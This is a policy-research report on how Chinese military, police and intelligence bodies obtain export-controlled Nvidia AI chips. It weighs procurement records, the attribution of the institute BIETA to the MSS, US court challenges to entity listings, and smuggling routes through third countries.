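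The period these counts cover begins well before the chip controls of October 2022, so they do not measure violations. An earlier study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded that the AI chips then going to PLA units and defense companies had probably not needed a US license. GPUs were mostly uncontrolled, and the military end-user rule did not apply to foreign-made chips shipped from outside the United States. Some of the A100 records probably date from that time. The H100 records are stronger evidence of an attempt to get around the controls. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in volume at about the time the controls took effect, so nearly all of these notices must date from a period when sending the chip to China required a license.

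The buyers belong to almost every branch of the PLA. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), the Cyberspace Force was the largest buyer, and other units worked on simulations of nuclear explosions and on war games. Few notices specify what the hardware is for, but in one from January 2024, a Cyberspace Force unit in Beijing sought four servers with A100s and required that they run hashcat, a widely used password-cracking program. Costello thinks the unit most likely wanted to break into password-protected accounts. This is a reasonable reading for a military cyber unit, although security teams also use hashcat to test their own organization's passwords.

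Most of the requests that researchers have described are for no more than a few servers. But the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded a Chinese distributor a contract worth about 396 million yuan ($55 million) for a cluster of 474 computers.

The records also suggest the controls made chips harder to buy. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a Cyberspace Force research institute on the Entity List since 2019, could not complete some tenders after the controls and had to reissue them in another form. WireScreen found that military units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, so that the purchase looked domestic. An analyst who searched only for foreign servers would miss these purchases. The study also traces 374 suppliers, from large listed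 firms to shell companies with one employee.

The number of chips the PLA obtained is disputed. The records show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips but, as The New York Times noted, do not document final delivery. Costello told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, but "irrefutably" is too strong without proof of delivery. At least some of the chips probably arrived, since there were many notices over several years, including awards to established distributors.

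Nvidia's reply understates how many chips the PLA sought. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", but more than 300 of the records name one of the four Nvidia chips above. Even if many are duplicates and each was for a single chip, the total is far more than a few dozen. Nvidia's stronger point is that these requests are small compared with the 100,000 or more chips in a leading AI system, though that comparison matters mainly for training the most advanced models.

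In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick published similar conclusions about demand, based on their own collection of PLA requests. Besides the laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s, they describe a July 2025 request for a server with H20s, which were controlled by then, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". They think such a system could help model weapons. Some other requests were for rented computing. WireScreen and CSET both used PLA notices from 2023 to 2025, so the same notice may well be in both collections, and adding their totals could count it twice.

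### Universities and research institutes

Universities are the other large group of buyers, and some have close military ties. In their 2024 investigation, C4ADS and the *New York Times* identified 12 state-affiliated organizations that bought restricted Nvidia chips after October 2022. Several were on the Entity List for supporting military modernization, and others were large state universities or research laboratories.

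Baptista, a Reuters reporter, found more recent cases in March 2026 by checking public tender documents from 2025 and early 2026. Four universities had bought restricted chips in servers made by the American company Super Micro. Two of them, Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, have links to the PLA and are on the Entity List. In July 2025, Harbin announced that it had bought a system with eight A100s, and in March 2026, Beihang announced that it had bought a workstation with four. Two other universities, one linked to the military, had sought similar machines, but it was unclear whether they bought any. Reuters could not establish where the servers came from.

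C4ADS ran a wider search of contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or roughly $30,000 each. The chips were often part of large orders for many products, and often came from regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products. In one case, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an institute under the industry ministry, awarded a contract for four A100s to a subsidiary of the state-linked technology group Tsinghua Unigroup. As of June 2026, Nvidia did not list the subsidiary as an authorized distributor.

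C4ADS also states that universities used their academic status to obscure "ties to intelligence and military entities". Its published examples give this claim only modest support. In one, Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, and had not yet awarded the contract. The university raises concern because it has supplied a ship design institute that belongs to a state-owned defense manufacturer. This connects it to the defense industry but does not make an intelligence service the likely user of the chips. A later C4ADS report (2026) more cautiously describes most of the buyers as having ties to the government and the defense industry.

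WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) covers 54 Tsinghua procurement records from November 2025 to May 2026 and reports awards for A100s, H100s and the newer RTX 5090. Bloomberg has also found military-linked universities seeking the H200. These findings show that controlled chips remain on sale in China. The security services could use the same resellers, but the findings do not show that any of them has bought these chips.

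### The police, Xinjiang and the MSS

Nobody has published a study of police demand for AI chips comparable to WireScreen's work on the military. Haver found 144 procurement records from 2008 to 2022 that mention Beijing Ryan Wende, a reseller of foreign forensic and security equipment. The company had won the contract in 103 of them, and most of its customers were public security bodies. These records show that police forces at every level have long bought foreign technology through specialist resellers, but they don't show that police bought AI servers this way.

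In September 2025 the American news agency AP published an investigation that used over 4,000 procurement bids from the magazine ChinaFile, along with leaked emails and marketing material. Many of the bids showed Chinese police buying American and other foreign technology. AP concluded that American companies had "to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state" and had sold billions of dollars of technology to the police, the government and surveillance companies. That total covers much more than AI chips, so it can't be used to estimate how many controlled chips the police now have.

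Analysts may miss police purchases because of the terms they search for. A search for "A100" or "H100" finds buyers of the most powerful chips. A police bureau that wants to match faces from a few hundred cameras can use cheaper chips, and it may buy them as part of a complete video system whose procurement notice mentions no chip in the title. These purchases are therefore among the hardest to find with the usual search terms, and they are also the ones for which it matters most whether local police count as "national police."

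One way around this problem is to search by place. For a report on data centers in Xinjiang, C4ADS (2026) examined regional government documents from 2024 and 2025 and found references to American and Taiwanese technology across many projects. It also found contracts between China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, which runs the Yanqi Vocational Technical School. A 2024 contract for the school specifies American processors and graphics cards, along with face recognition hardware, for a system that tracks students' movements, meals and compliance with a curfew. Researchers and governments have criticized vocational schools in the region as places of indoctrination and detention.

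The chips in the Yanqi contract are below the control threshold, and C4ADS treats the case as evidence of a gap in the controls. That gap may be narrower than it seems, because BIS put the Corps on the Entity List in 2021, so a supplier needs a license to send it even ordinary items that are subject to the EAR. Whether the license requirement covers the school depends partly on whether the school is a separate legal body. The Corps is also not part of the police system, so the contract is a good example of surveillance with uncontrolled chips but not of a purchase by a public security bureau.

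Some military records could easily be mistaken for police records. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for face and gait recognition and for tools that recover deleted data. The PLA has its own internal security tasks, including protecting its bases, so these requests are not evidence of what the police were buying.

None of these studies identifies an MSS department or bureau as the buyer of a controlled chip. This is weak evidence that the MSS buys none, since an intelligence service can keep its purchases secret and not publish records of them.

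### What the records leave out

A chip's appearance in a procurement notice is weak evidence of when it entered China. Traders imported many A100s lawfully before October 2022, and used ones are still on the market, so a contract awarded in 2026 may be for old stock. That could be an innocent explanation for an ordinary company's purchase, but it helps much less when the buyer is on the Entity List, as Beihang is, because even a sale inside China would normally need its own license. An import date before October 2022 suggests that nobody smuggled the chip, but the last seller may still have broken the rules.

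Secondhand stock is also hard to recognize from a notice. The Logistics Support Department's January 2025 notice required "genuine licensed products", which suggests that the department was at least worried about what resellers might supply. We can't tell from the notice what the department received, if anything.

Some notices conceal the buyer by leaving out the name or giving only "a certain unit" or "a certain university". According to The Wire China, a concealed name generally indicates a sensitive, state-controlled organization, and an unnamed university is often a military school. This helps in deciding which notices to examine more closely, but it is not enough to attribute a purchase to a particular service. The buyer could be a PLA unit, a defense company or a state security bureau, so a study that counted all concealed buyers as military would probably hide any MSS purchases among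 them.

Supplier records can also be misleading. The same magazine compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partner companies with WireScreen's procurement data and found that at least 23 had won contracts since 2022 with Entity List organizations tied to the military. But the records did not show that every contract included Nvidia products. One partner, Shandong Yiran, had supplied a naval aviation university, an unnamed military unit and an unnamed university in Qingdao, and it told the magazine that none of those deals included Nvidia products.

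Counting notices may also exaggerate the number of purchases, because a request, a failed tender, a second attempt and an award can all concern the same server. But secret purchases and those by private companies are mostly missing from the records, which causes an undercount that is probably much larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, whereas C4ADS found 56 chips in six and a half months of university contracts. Procurement records are good for identifying particular buyers, but they cannot be used to measure how much hardware the security services have.

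### Shrinking access from abroad

Foreign researchers can now see less of this material than they once could. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through connections in 14 countries and found that more than half were unreachable from abroad. About 10 percent of the sites explicitly blocked foreign visitors, and this blocking was concentrated in a few provinces and prefectures. Most of the other failures seemed to come from poor network connections and fragmented infrastructure.

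Company data have also become harder to get. According to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*, the corporate database Qichacha began asking users for a Chinese phone number in April 2023, and a competitor, Tianyancha, no longer opened for users overseas. American government agencies and think tanks had relied on Qichacha, and C4ADS had cited it in a report on defense trade between China and Russia. MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* found that Chinese authorities were requiring commercial data providers to restrict foreign access. Without these databases, an analyst who finds an award notice may be unable to check who owns the winning bidder.

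The research seems to be one cause of the restrictions. McFall (2023), in *China clamps down on access to public data*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Beijing acted partly because American think tanks were using such data to study links between civilian companies and the military. Brussee cites a 2022 policy document in which China's cabinet called for preventing state secrets from leaking when data is aggregated. Analysts use procurement notices in this way, combining many harmless ones that together can reveal what a military unit is building. The PLA has also tightened its own procedures. Wang, in *China's military disqualifies procurement company for 'serious risks' of leaked secrets*, reports that the PLA barred a tendering company that had sent confidential information by email and WeChat while buying for the Strategic Support Force.

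These losses make it hard to compare years. McFaul and colleagues were missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so they compared only May through December of each year. AI-related awards in those months rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. Comparing full years would have overstated the growth because of the missing contracts. A later fall in the number of notices could mean either that the PLA was buying less or only that it was publishing less.

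This problem probably affects the police figures most, because provincial, city and county bureaus do most of the buying and access to local websites from abroad varies widely. Brussee's test covered government websites in general and did not measure police notices separately. But if one province blocks foreign visitors and its neighbor does not, a researcher abroad could easily conclude that only the neighbor's police are buying American hardware.

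Outsiders also have trouble checking work that is already published. Probasco and colleagues cite no individual documents, partly because the material is sensitive, and the requests they quote are no longer online. C4ADS keeps its records in its own files and provides them on request, while the documents Burgiss describes are on a subscription service. A saved copy can be good evidence, but a skeptical reader increasingly has to ask the researchers for it. The reader can no longer open the original notice to see whether a chip request was an award, a failed tender or only a plan to buy.

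## Linking an institution to a security service

An award notice can name the buyer of a server without showing who the buyer works for. A county public security bureau is a police body, but a research institute with a bland technical name may belong to the MSS and never disclose it. Analysts then have to make an attribution, a judgment that an organization belongs to, serves or buys for a security service, and state how confident they are in it.

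### Grades of affiliation

News reports often call a Chinese organization "linked to" the MSS or the police, which can mean anything from being a department of the service to having once sold it goods. Six grades of link cover most cases. An organ is part of the service, like a provincial state security department. A subordinate institute also belongs to the service but does research, testing or teaching for it, as the Ministry of Public Security's Institute of Forensic Science does. A front is controlled by the service but presented as something else. A contractor has its own owners and does work the service commissions, such as building a database or breaking into a network. A supplier sells the service goods that it also sells to others. A university may have research ties to a service, through a joint laboratory or a grant, while most of its departments have no contact with it.

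These grades require different evidence. A contract can show that an organization is a contractor or supplier, but no number of contracts would show that the service controls it. To establish control, an analyst needs to know who owns the organization, appoints its head or employs its staff.

The grade also matters legally. The military end-user rule covers an MSS department and probably an MSS institute, even one that uses a front's name, but it does not cover most contractors and suppliers.

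### The BIETA case

Thorne's *BIETA* (2025), a report for Recorded Future, makes one of the more detailed public cases linking an institution to the MSS. It examines the Beijing Institute of Electronics Technology and Application (BIETA), which describes itself as a research organization for communications and information security. Thorne concludes that BIETA is "almost certainly" affiliated with the MSS, "very likely" led by it and "likely" a front for its First Research Institute. He infers this from several clues rather than from an official record. Each clue is stronger evidence the more common it is among real MSS fronts relative to ordinary Chinese institutes.

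BIETA's website gives an address in Beijing's Haidian district, either inside or next to the compound that Thorne considers almost certainly the MSS headquarters. Thorne leaves open which it is. An address inside the compound would be strong evidence of a link to the MSS, because an outside organization could hardly rent rooms there, but an address next door would be much weaker evidence, since Haidian has many research institutes.

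The best evidence linking BIETA to the MSS is the careers of its staff. Thorne looked at more than twenty current and former employees and found possible or clear MSS ties for four. Public profiles identify Wu Shizhong as a BIETA researcher, and in 2009 Wu headed the MSS's science and technology bureau. Wu also directed the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC), which Thorne and earlier researchers regard as the public face of an MSS bureau. One profile has Wu employed at BIETA while running CNITSEC. His BIETA post may have been honorary, but it would be odd for a serving intelligence official to lend his name to an unconnected institute.

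He Dequan was a senior engineer at BIETA from 1983, the year China created the MSS, and won a science and technology prize from the ministry in 1989. The public profiles do not explicitly place him at the MSS in those years, so Thorne uses the prize as evidence that he worked there. A ministry can also honor outside scientists, so the prize alone would show only that the MSS valued his work. But a prize from an intelligence service is stronger evidence that the winner works for it than a prize from an agriculture ministry would be, because few outsiders do research that an intelligence service could reward.

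You Xingang headed BIETA from 2008 to 2023, although some sources from those years name a different director. A You Xingang at the MSS First Research Institute won a national youth science award in 2003. Thorne thinks this is the same person, partly because BIETA's You Xingang graduated from university in 1984 and would have been about 39 in 2003, just under the award's usual age limit. The age check rules out some people with the same name, but not all. This match is the main evidence for the claim that BIETA is a front for that particular institute. The other evidence is that both bodies worked on electromagnetic shielding, a common engineering problem.

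The evidence on Zhou Linna is the weakest of the four. Zhou worked at BIETA until about 2017 and is a professor at the MSS-run University of International Relations in Beijing, but an academic could teach there without being an intelligence officer. An awards list includes an MSS member with the same name, but Thorne could not confirm that the two are the same person.

The university advertises "very close cooperation" with BIETA. Its cybersecurity school publicly names only three places where it sends interns, and two of them are BIETA and CNITSEC. This makes the arrangement look more like recruitment within one system than an ordinary internship placement, although any technical school needs places to send its interns and an institute with several laboratories would be a natural host.

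State ownership adds very little evidence that BIETA is linked to a security service, because many Chinese research institutes belong to the state. Thorne infers state ownership from the website of BIETA's subsidiary, a technology company known as CIII, which describes itself using a legal term for state enterprises. This makes it unlikely that BIETA is an independent private company.

Of 87 academic publications with a BIETA author between 1991 and 2023, at least 40 concern steganography, the hiding of information inside ordinary files such as photographs. Spies can use it to send messages, and hackers can use it to conceal malicious software. It is also an open academic field, closely related to the digital watermarking that publishers use to protect copyright. The topics show that BIETA's work would be useful to the MSS, but they don't show that the MSS directs it.

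Several of these clues depend on CNITSEC being part of the MSS. Wu and You both held posts at CNITSEC, He Dequan advised it, and the university sends interns there. If researchers were wrong about CNITSEC's place in the MSS, much of the case would weaken. But Wu's post in the ministry and the university's subordination to it don't depend on CNITSEC, and they are enough to make some affiliation between BIETA and the MSS convincing. BIETA's identification with the First Research Institute is much less certain.

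### What "almost certainly" and "likely" mean

Recorded Future takes its terms for probability from Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US intelligence agencies' standard for analytic writing. The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certainly" as 95 to 99 percent. Thorne's report refers to the directive but does not print the percentages, so a reader who doesn't know the scale could easily miss how much weaker "likely" is than the other two terms. On this scale, describing BIETA as "likely" a front for the First Research Institute leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that it is not.

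The best-supported claim, that BIETA is affiliated with the MSS, is also the vaguest, since some people would call a contractor affiliated. This is a problem for export control because BIETA would fall most clearly within the legal definition of an intelligence organization if it were an MSS institute under another name, and that claim has the least support.

The directive also separates probability from confidence, which describes how good the sources and reasoning are. An analyst can judge something very likely but have low confidence in that judgment if it rests on two old web pages.

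Such distinctions tend to disappear as others repeat a finding. Thorne wrote that neither BIETA nor CIII is known to engage in illicit activity. SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Exposes Role of Beijing Research Institute in China's Cyber Operations* states flatly that they do not, and calls both "almost certainly front organizations of the MSS". Thorne's own summary partly explains the second claim, because it places both "almost certainly" within a wider network of fronts. But he found no direct link between CIII and the MSS, and connects the company to the ministry only through its parent.

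An error about BIETA would also affect conclusions about organizations linked to it. Between 2013 and 2017, BIETA had at least one contract with NSFocus, a leading Chinese cybersecurity company, for unknown work. The contract is an ordinary one unless BIETA is an MSS front, in which case NSFocus may have been an MSS contractor, possibly without knowing it.

Thorne's report covers foreign technology in general and does not show that BIETA or CIII bought AI chips. CIII advertises American and European software for detecting steganography, testing networks and modeling battlefields. Even for this software, the evidence is mostly advertising, some of it probably out of date. The American developer of one of the modeling programs told Recorded Future that it does no business in China, and its parent company found no record of sales to BIETA or CIII. An award notice for GPU servers that named BIETA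 would be important because of the attribution, but the attribution alone is not evidence of a purchase.

### How ASPI grades universities

Universities pose a different problem because their links to the security services are often public but involve only part of the institution. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, has rated these links since 2019 in its China Defence Universities Tracker. According to ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025), the tracker now covers more than 180 institutions, including three that belong to the MSS and four police universities. ASPI rates almost all of them low, medium, high or very high risk based on how closely they are tied to China's military and security apparatus.

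ASPI bases its ratings on a matrix of risk factors, including the number of defense laboratories and defense research topics, the extent of partnerships with the defense industry, the government agency that supervises the university, and known cases of espionage. It also considers other factors case by case. It rated Shanghai University high risk partly because of the university's links to China's territorial ambitions in the South and East China Seas. Those links have little to do with whether the university's engineers would transfer a server to someone else.

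ASPI states that the tracker is not a blacklist and that institutions missing from it may still present a risk. After the tracker's first release, Chinese universities and agencies deleted some of the web pages it cited, including some that gave a university's security clearance level.

A university's overall rating is weak evidence about a purchase by one of its laboratories. *China's military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities*, an article in ASPI's magazine The Strategist, reported that the original research had found nearly 200 defense laboratories across nearly 100 civilian universities. That averages about two per university, and a large university can have hundreds of laboratories. If a medical imaging group at such a university buys eight GPUs, a defense laboratory elsewhere on campus does not make the PLA the user of those chips. The rating also combines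 military, police and intelligence ties, so a university may score very high because of missile research, without any contact with the MSS.

However, laboratories in one university may share computing centers, staff and purchasing offices, and an outsider who sees only the university's name on an invoice cannot tell who will use the equipment. A high rating is therefore a good reason for a seller to ask which laboratory will run the equipment and who else can use it. If the university itself is on the Entity List, the seller needs a license for the covered items no matter which laboratory wants them.

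### Why most flags can be wrong

Another problem with screening large numbers of organizations is that even a fairly accurate test can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose that 10,000 Chinese technology firms want to buy servers and 100 of them are linked to a security service. A test catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900, which is 495 firms. Only about 15 percent of the 585 flagged firms are linked. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever linked firms are rare, because even a small error rate among the many unlinked firms produces more flags than the linked firms can.

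An analyst can improve these odds by testing a pool in which more of the firms are linked. If all 100 linked firms are among 1,000 that have won police or military contracts, the same test flags 90 of them and 45 others, so two-thirds of the flags are correct. Running a second test on the 585 firms originally flagged also helps. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, it leaves about 106 firms, of which 81 are linked. That raises the share of correct flags to about 77 percent, but the two tests together miss 19 of the 100 linked firms.

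It is hard to find tests whose errors are unrelated. Two databases may have copied the same mistaken company profile, and in the BIETA case several clues depend on a connection to CNITSEC. Starting from the original pool of 10,000, an analyst would need three independent tests of this quality before a flagged firm was "almost certainly" linked in the directive's sense. A single clue, such as a state award or a joint laboratory, can therefore justify asking a customer more questions but can rarely support an attribution.

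### Court challenges to the Pentagon's list

American courts have examined this kind of evidence mainly in disputes over the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. The list is separate from the Entity List and does not itself restrict chip exports. But companies can challenge their listing under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts overturn arbitrary or unsupported agency decisions.

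The phone maker Xiaomi won the first major case. In January 2021, the Defense Department had put it on a list that would have barred Americans from holding its shares. The law the department used covered companies "affiliated with" the PLA and defined the PLA to include China's police and intelligence services. In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the department's decision rested on a two-page memo and two facts: Xiaomi was investing in AI and 5G mobile networks, and its chief executive had received a state award for building "Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

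Neither fact persuaded the court. Phone makers everywhere were investing in the same technologies, and more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the maker of a well-known chili sauce and the leaders of an infant formula company. The judge also read "affiliated" narrowly, to mean effective control or common ownership. That reading would cover a security service's front or subordinate institute, but not an ordinary supplier. The court blocked the listing in March, and *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021) reports that the department agreed to drop it two months later.

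The department now bases its list on a different law with wider categories, which Congress extended in 2024, and weaker links can be enough. It lists the drone maker DJI partly because China's economic planning agency recognized the company as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", one of 1,636. The department relied on a news article that described the subsidies and tax breaks such centers receive. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) accepted for a federal appeals court the inference that DJI was receiving these benefits, and noted that the threshold for sufficient evidence "is not high". This recognition resembles Xiaomi's award, but the current law expressly covers companies that knowingly receive certain kinds of state assistance, so the evidence fitted the legal category much better.

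DJI still won on one point. The department had redacted its entire explanation of how the company contributes to China's defense industry, and the lower court had assembled a justification from other parts of the record. Garcia held that a court may judge an agency only on the reasons the agency gave, and sent the question back. The department had already listed DJI again in June 2026, with new reasons that included a direct affiliation with the People's Armed Police. The appeals court did not decide whether the facts support those new reasons.

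A week before the DJI ruling, another judge blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a pharmaceutical services company. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the court found all three reasons the department gave for the listing factually deficient. Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2026) adds that the department had misread its own evidence about the company's state and military ties. So judges still check whether the sources support the claim, even in national security cases where they defer heavily to the government.

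In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the appeals court held that the department must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. The department had objected that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties, for example by moving assets into new entities. The court was not convinced, because Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, is publicly traded and already knew it was a target. But it allowed the government to delay notice where it can show a particular need. That would be easier to show for a suspected MSS front, since a front by definition conceals its ties. Hesai stayed on the list while the department reconsidered.

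More cases are under way. Pan and Dey (2026) report that the memory chip maker CXMT has sued over its listing. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would end the listing, but it withdrew the notice the same day. Alibaba sued over its own listing in June. It is approved to buy H200s despite being listed, so the Pentagon's label evidently does not determine who may buy chips.

### Challenging an Entity List decision

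A company on the Entity List has far fewer legal options. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from ordinary APA review, which *Contrary to National Security* identifies as the key to Xiaomi's success. The company can argue only that BIS acted entirely outside its legal powers.

Changji Esquel, a textile company that BIS had listed over forced labor in Xinjiang, challenged its listing in court and lost at a preliminary stage. The company denied the accusation and argued that BIS had not given the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires. Writing for the appeals court in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Katsas (2022) doubted that a company could use this kind of claim to enforce a regulation at all. The company must show that the agency broke a clear and mandatory command in the statute, and a routine factual mistake is not enough.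 The opinion repeats an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". A court might therefore never examine whether BIS had confused two people with the same name, an error that could undermine the BIETA attribution.

Companies can also have trouble finding out why BIS listed them. Moloney (2025) criticizes the listings for a lack of transparency and long delays. Another memory chip maker, YMTC, suspects that its listing was an error. It sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Relied on Inaccurate Information From Competitor for Entity Listing, YMTC Says* (2025). WorldECR (2025) reports that a judge declined to rule for either side because BIS had not explained enough about the withheld memos to show that the law protects them from disclosure.

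The Hesai decision may give some listed companies a new argument, because it rests on the Constitution rather than the APA. One precedent for it involved a police chief who posted notices forbidding shops to sell liquor to a named woman. The Supreme Court held that she was entitled to a hearing before the notices were posted. An Entity List entry similarly names an organization in public and restricts what others may sell to it. But foreign organizations without a substantial presence in the United States generally cannot claim these constitutional rights. A company with American subsidiaries might be able to use the argument, but a research institute in Beijing probably could not and would have to petition the committee that decides on listings.

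## Tracing ownership, resellers and shipments through third countries

Once investigators know who a buyer works for, they still have to find out how an American-designed server reached the buyer and who broke the law along the way. Nvidia sells mostly to server builders and distributors, so a server usually passes through one or more intermediaries between the seller and the end-user, such as resellers, integrators, shell companies, universities and cloud providers. Each sale leaves records, but often in a country where American investigators have no powers.

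### From the chip designer to the end-user

Nvidia designs its chips, and contract manufacturers, mainly in Taiwan, make them. Nvidia sells most of them to companies that build servers, such as Dell and Super Micro. Its invoices and serial numbers show which builder received which chips, and BIS can ask for these records. In May 2025, investigators requested Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, according to a joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia's sale to a builder in the United States is not an export and needs no license. Nvidia would be liable only if it knew an illegal export would follow.

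The builder sells the finished server to a distributor or directly to a customer. If the server leaves from an American port, the exporter must file a declaration in the government's Automated Export System listing the goods, their value and the recipient. The exporter must also keep its own records of the deal for five years. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists both duties among the paperwork requirements. Officials can search the declarations, but outside researchers can't because the law keeps them confidential. A server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia has no such declaration. The Export Administration Regulations may still require a license for it, but BIS would have to get the documents from the builder or Taiwan's customs service.

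An exporter that ships without a required license is liable for civil penalties even if it made an honest mistake. A criminal charge, such as the one against a co-founder of Super Micro, requires proof that the person acted willfully.

A distributor or reseller in a third country declares a server to local customs when it imports it, and again if it exports it to China. The EAR treat the second shipment as a reexport, so the reseller needs a US license and is liable if it ships without one. But it files no declaration with the US government, and its own government may not regard the shipment as an offense. Fortune (2025) reported in June that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, so a Malaysian customs officer had little reason to stop one. Malaysia has since tightened its rules.

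Inside China, the last seller is often an integrator, a company that combines hardware and software into a working system. Its contract, tax invoice and delivery receipt would show who received the server. Normally only the two parties and the Chinese authorities can see these documents, although a public buyer may publish an award notice. Transferring a controlled chip from one Chinese company to another generally requires a license too, so an integrator that does this without one is also liable under American law. BIS can rarely collect a fine from a company with no assets abroad, and it usually puts the company on the Entity List, as it did with the supplier Sitonholy in 2024.

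One supply chain is almost entirely publicly documented. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a server builder in California, which sold 32 server racks to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat. Each rack holds 72 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. A Chinese startup then rented computing time on them, an arrangement lawyers consider legal.

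Aivres's ownership is the least certain part of this chain. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026) describes the company as the renamed American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that BIS listed in 2023. Because Aivres does not disclose its ownership, Tom's Hardware reports only that some people claim Inspur owns part of it.

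### Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia

Data companies sell customs records of individual shipments from some countries, and outside researchers search these for controlled chips bound for China. C4ADS found 50 shipments of Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of roughly $270,000 each, which is about the price of one server with eight H100s.

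A customs entry typically gives the exporter, the recipient, the goods and their declared value. Researchers can find a controlled chip only if the exporter identified it in the entry, whether out of honesty or carelessness. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, so it would have missed any that a smuggler declared as "computer parts". It says its findings "almost certainly understate" the trade.

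The recipient on the form may not be the final buyer either, since a Hong Kong company may be a freight agent or another reseller. AEOW/INPACT (2025), a group of open-source investigators, found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, bound for two Chinese companies. One trail led from Etron Vietnam to Suzhou Etron Technologies in China. Their names suggest that the two companies are related, though an analyst would need registry records to confirm it. If they are, the buyer may have used its own affiliate to import the chips. Nothing in the shipments connects either Chinese company to a security service.

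In its 2024 work with the *New York Times*, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan that contained restricted chips and then send similar hardware onward. Customs entries can match a type of product, but without serial numbers they cannot prove that the same servers came in and left.

Governments can lose track of servers as well. In early 2025 Singapore was investigating Dell and Super Micro servers that had left the country for Malaysia. K. Shanmugam, a Singaporean minister, could not say whether Malaysia was "a final destination" or only a stop on the way (Fortune, 2025). Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States for more information.

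Customs records are useful for finding routes and companies, but they miss nearly all of the trade. The 50 shipments would contain around 450 chips at about $30,000 each, the average price in the university contracts that C4ADS studied. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against one Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, that case would involve more than 7,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total computing power for AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, according to The Wire China.

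### Suppliers inside China

Some of the 374 suppliers in Costello's study of military procurement seem to have been set up to sell to the military. WireScreen found one-employee firms that only bid for contracts from a single buyer on the Entity List. Others increased their registered capital 64-fold, switched in one day from food trading to GPU distribution, or changed owners in step with procurement cycles.

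Changes in a small trading company's name, owners, line of business or registered capital are weak evidence on their own. Such companies change for many reasons, and more registered capital may simply make a bidder look more solid. A company whose only customer is on the Entity List is much harder to explain innocently. Costello sees the shell companies and new names as a response to the controls, which is plausible, but a comparison with suppliers of ordinary office computers would show how unusual they are.

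The Nvidia chips that military units requested inside Chinese-brand servers are harder to trace, because the chip and the server may have been sold and shipped separately. A customs entry would describe a loose GPU board, the award notice would describe a Chinese server, and perhaps only the integrator that assembled them would have records of both. Sugon and Inspur, two of these brands, are on the Entity List, so neither can lawfully receive a controlled chip without a license. The chips could have come from old stock or from a smuggler.

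At least one supplier is a well-known company. WireScreen identifies the distributor that won the National University of Defense Technology's contract as Digital China, which is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange.

Nvidia's partners include companies with military customers. The Wire China found 19 that had won bids from five of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities with close ties to the defense industry. All seven are on the Entity List. One of the partners, Amax Information Technologies (Suzhou), won contracts worth more than 7 million yuan ($1 million) from four of the universities. Its parent company is publicly traded in Taiwan and says it is headquartered in California. An American representative of Amax said she could not answer questions about the contracts, and its China team did not respond.

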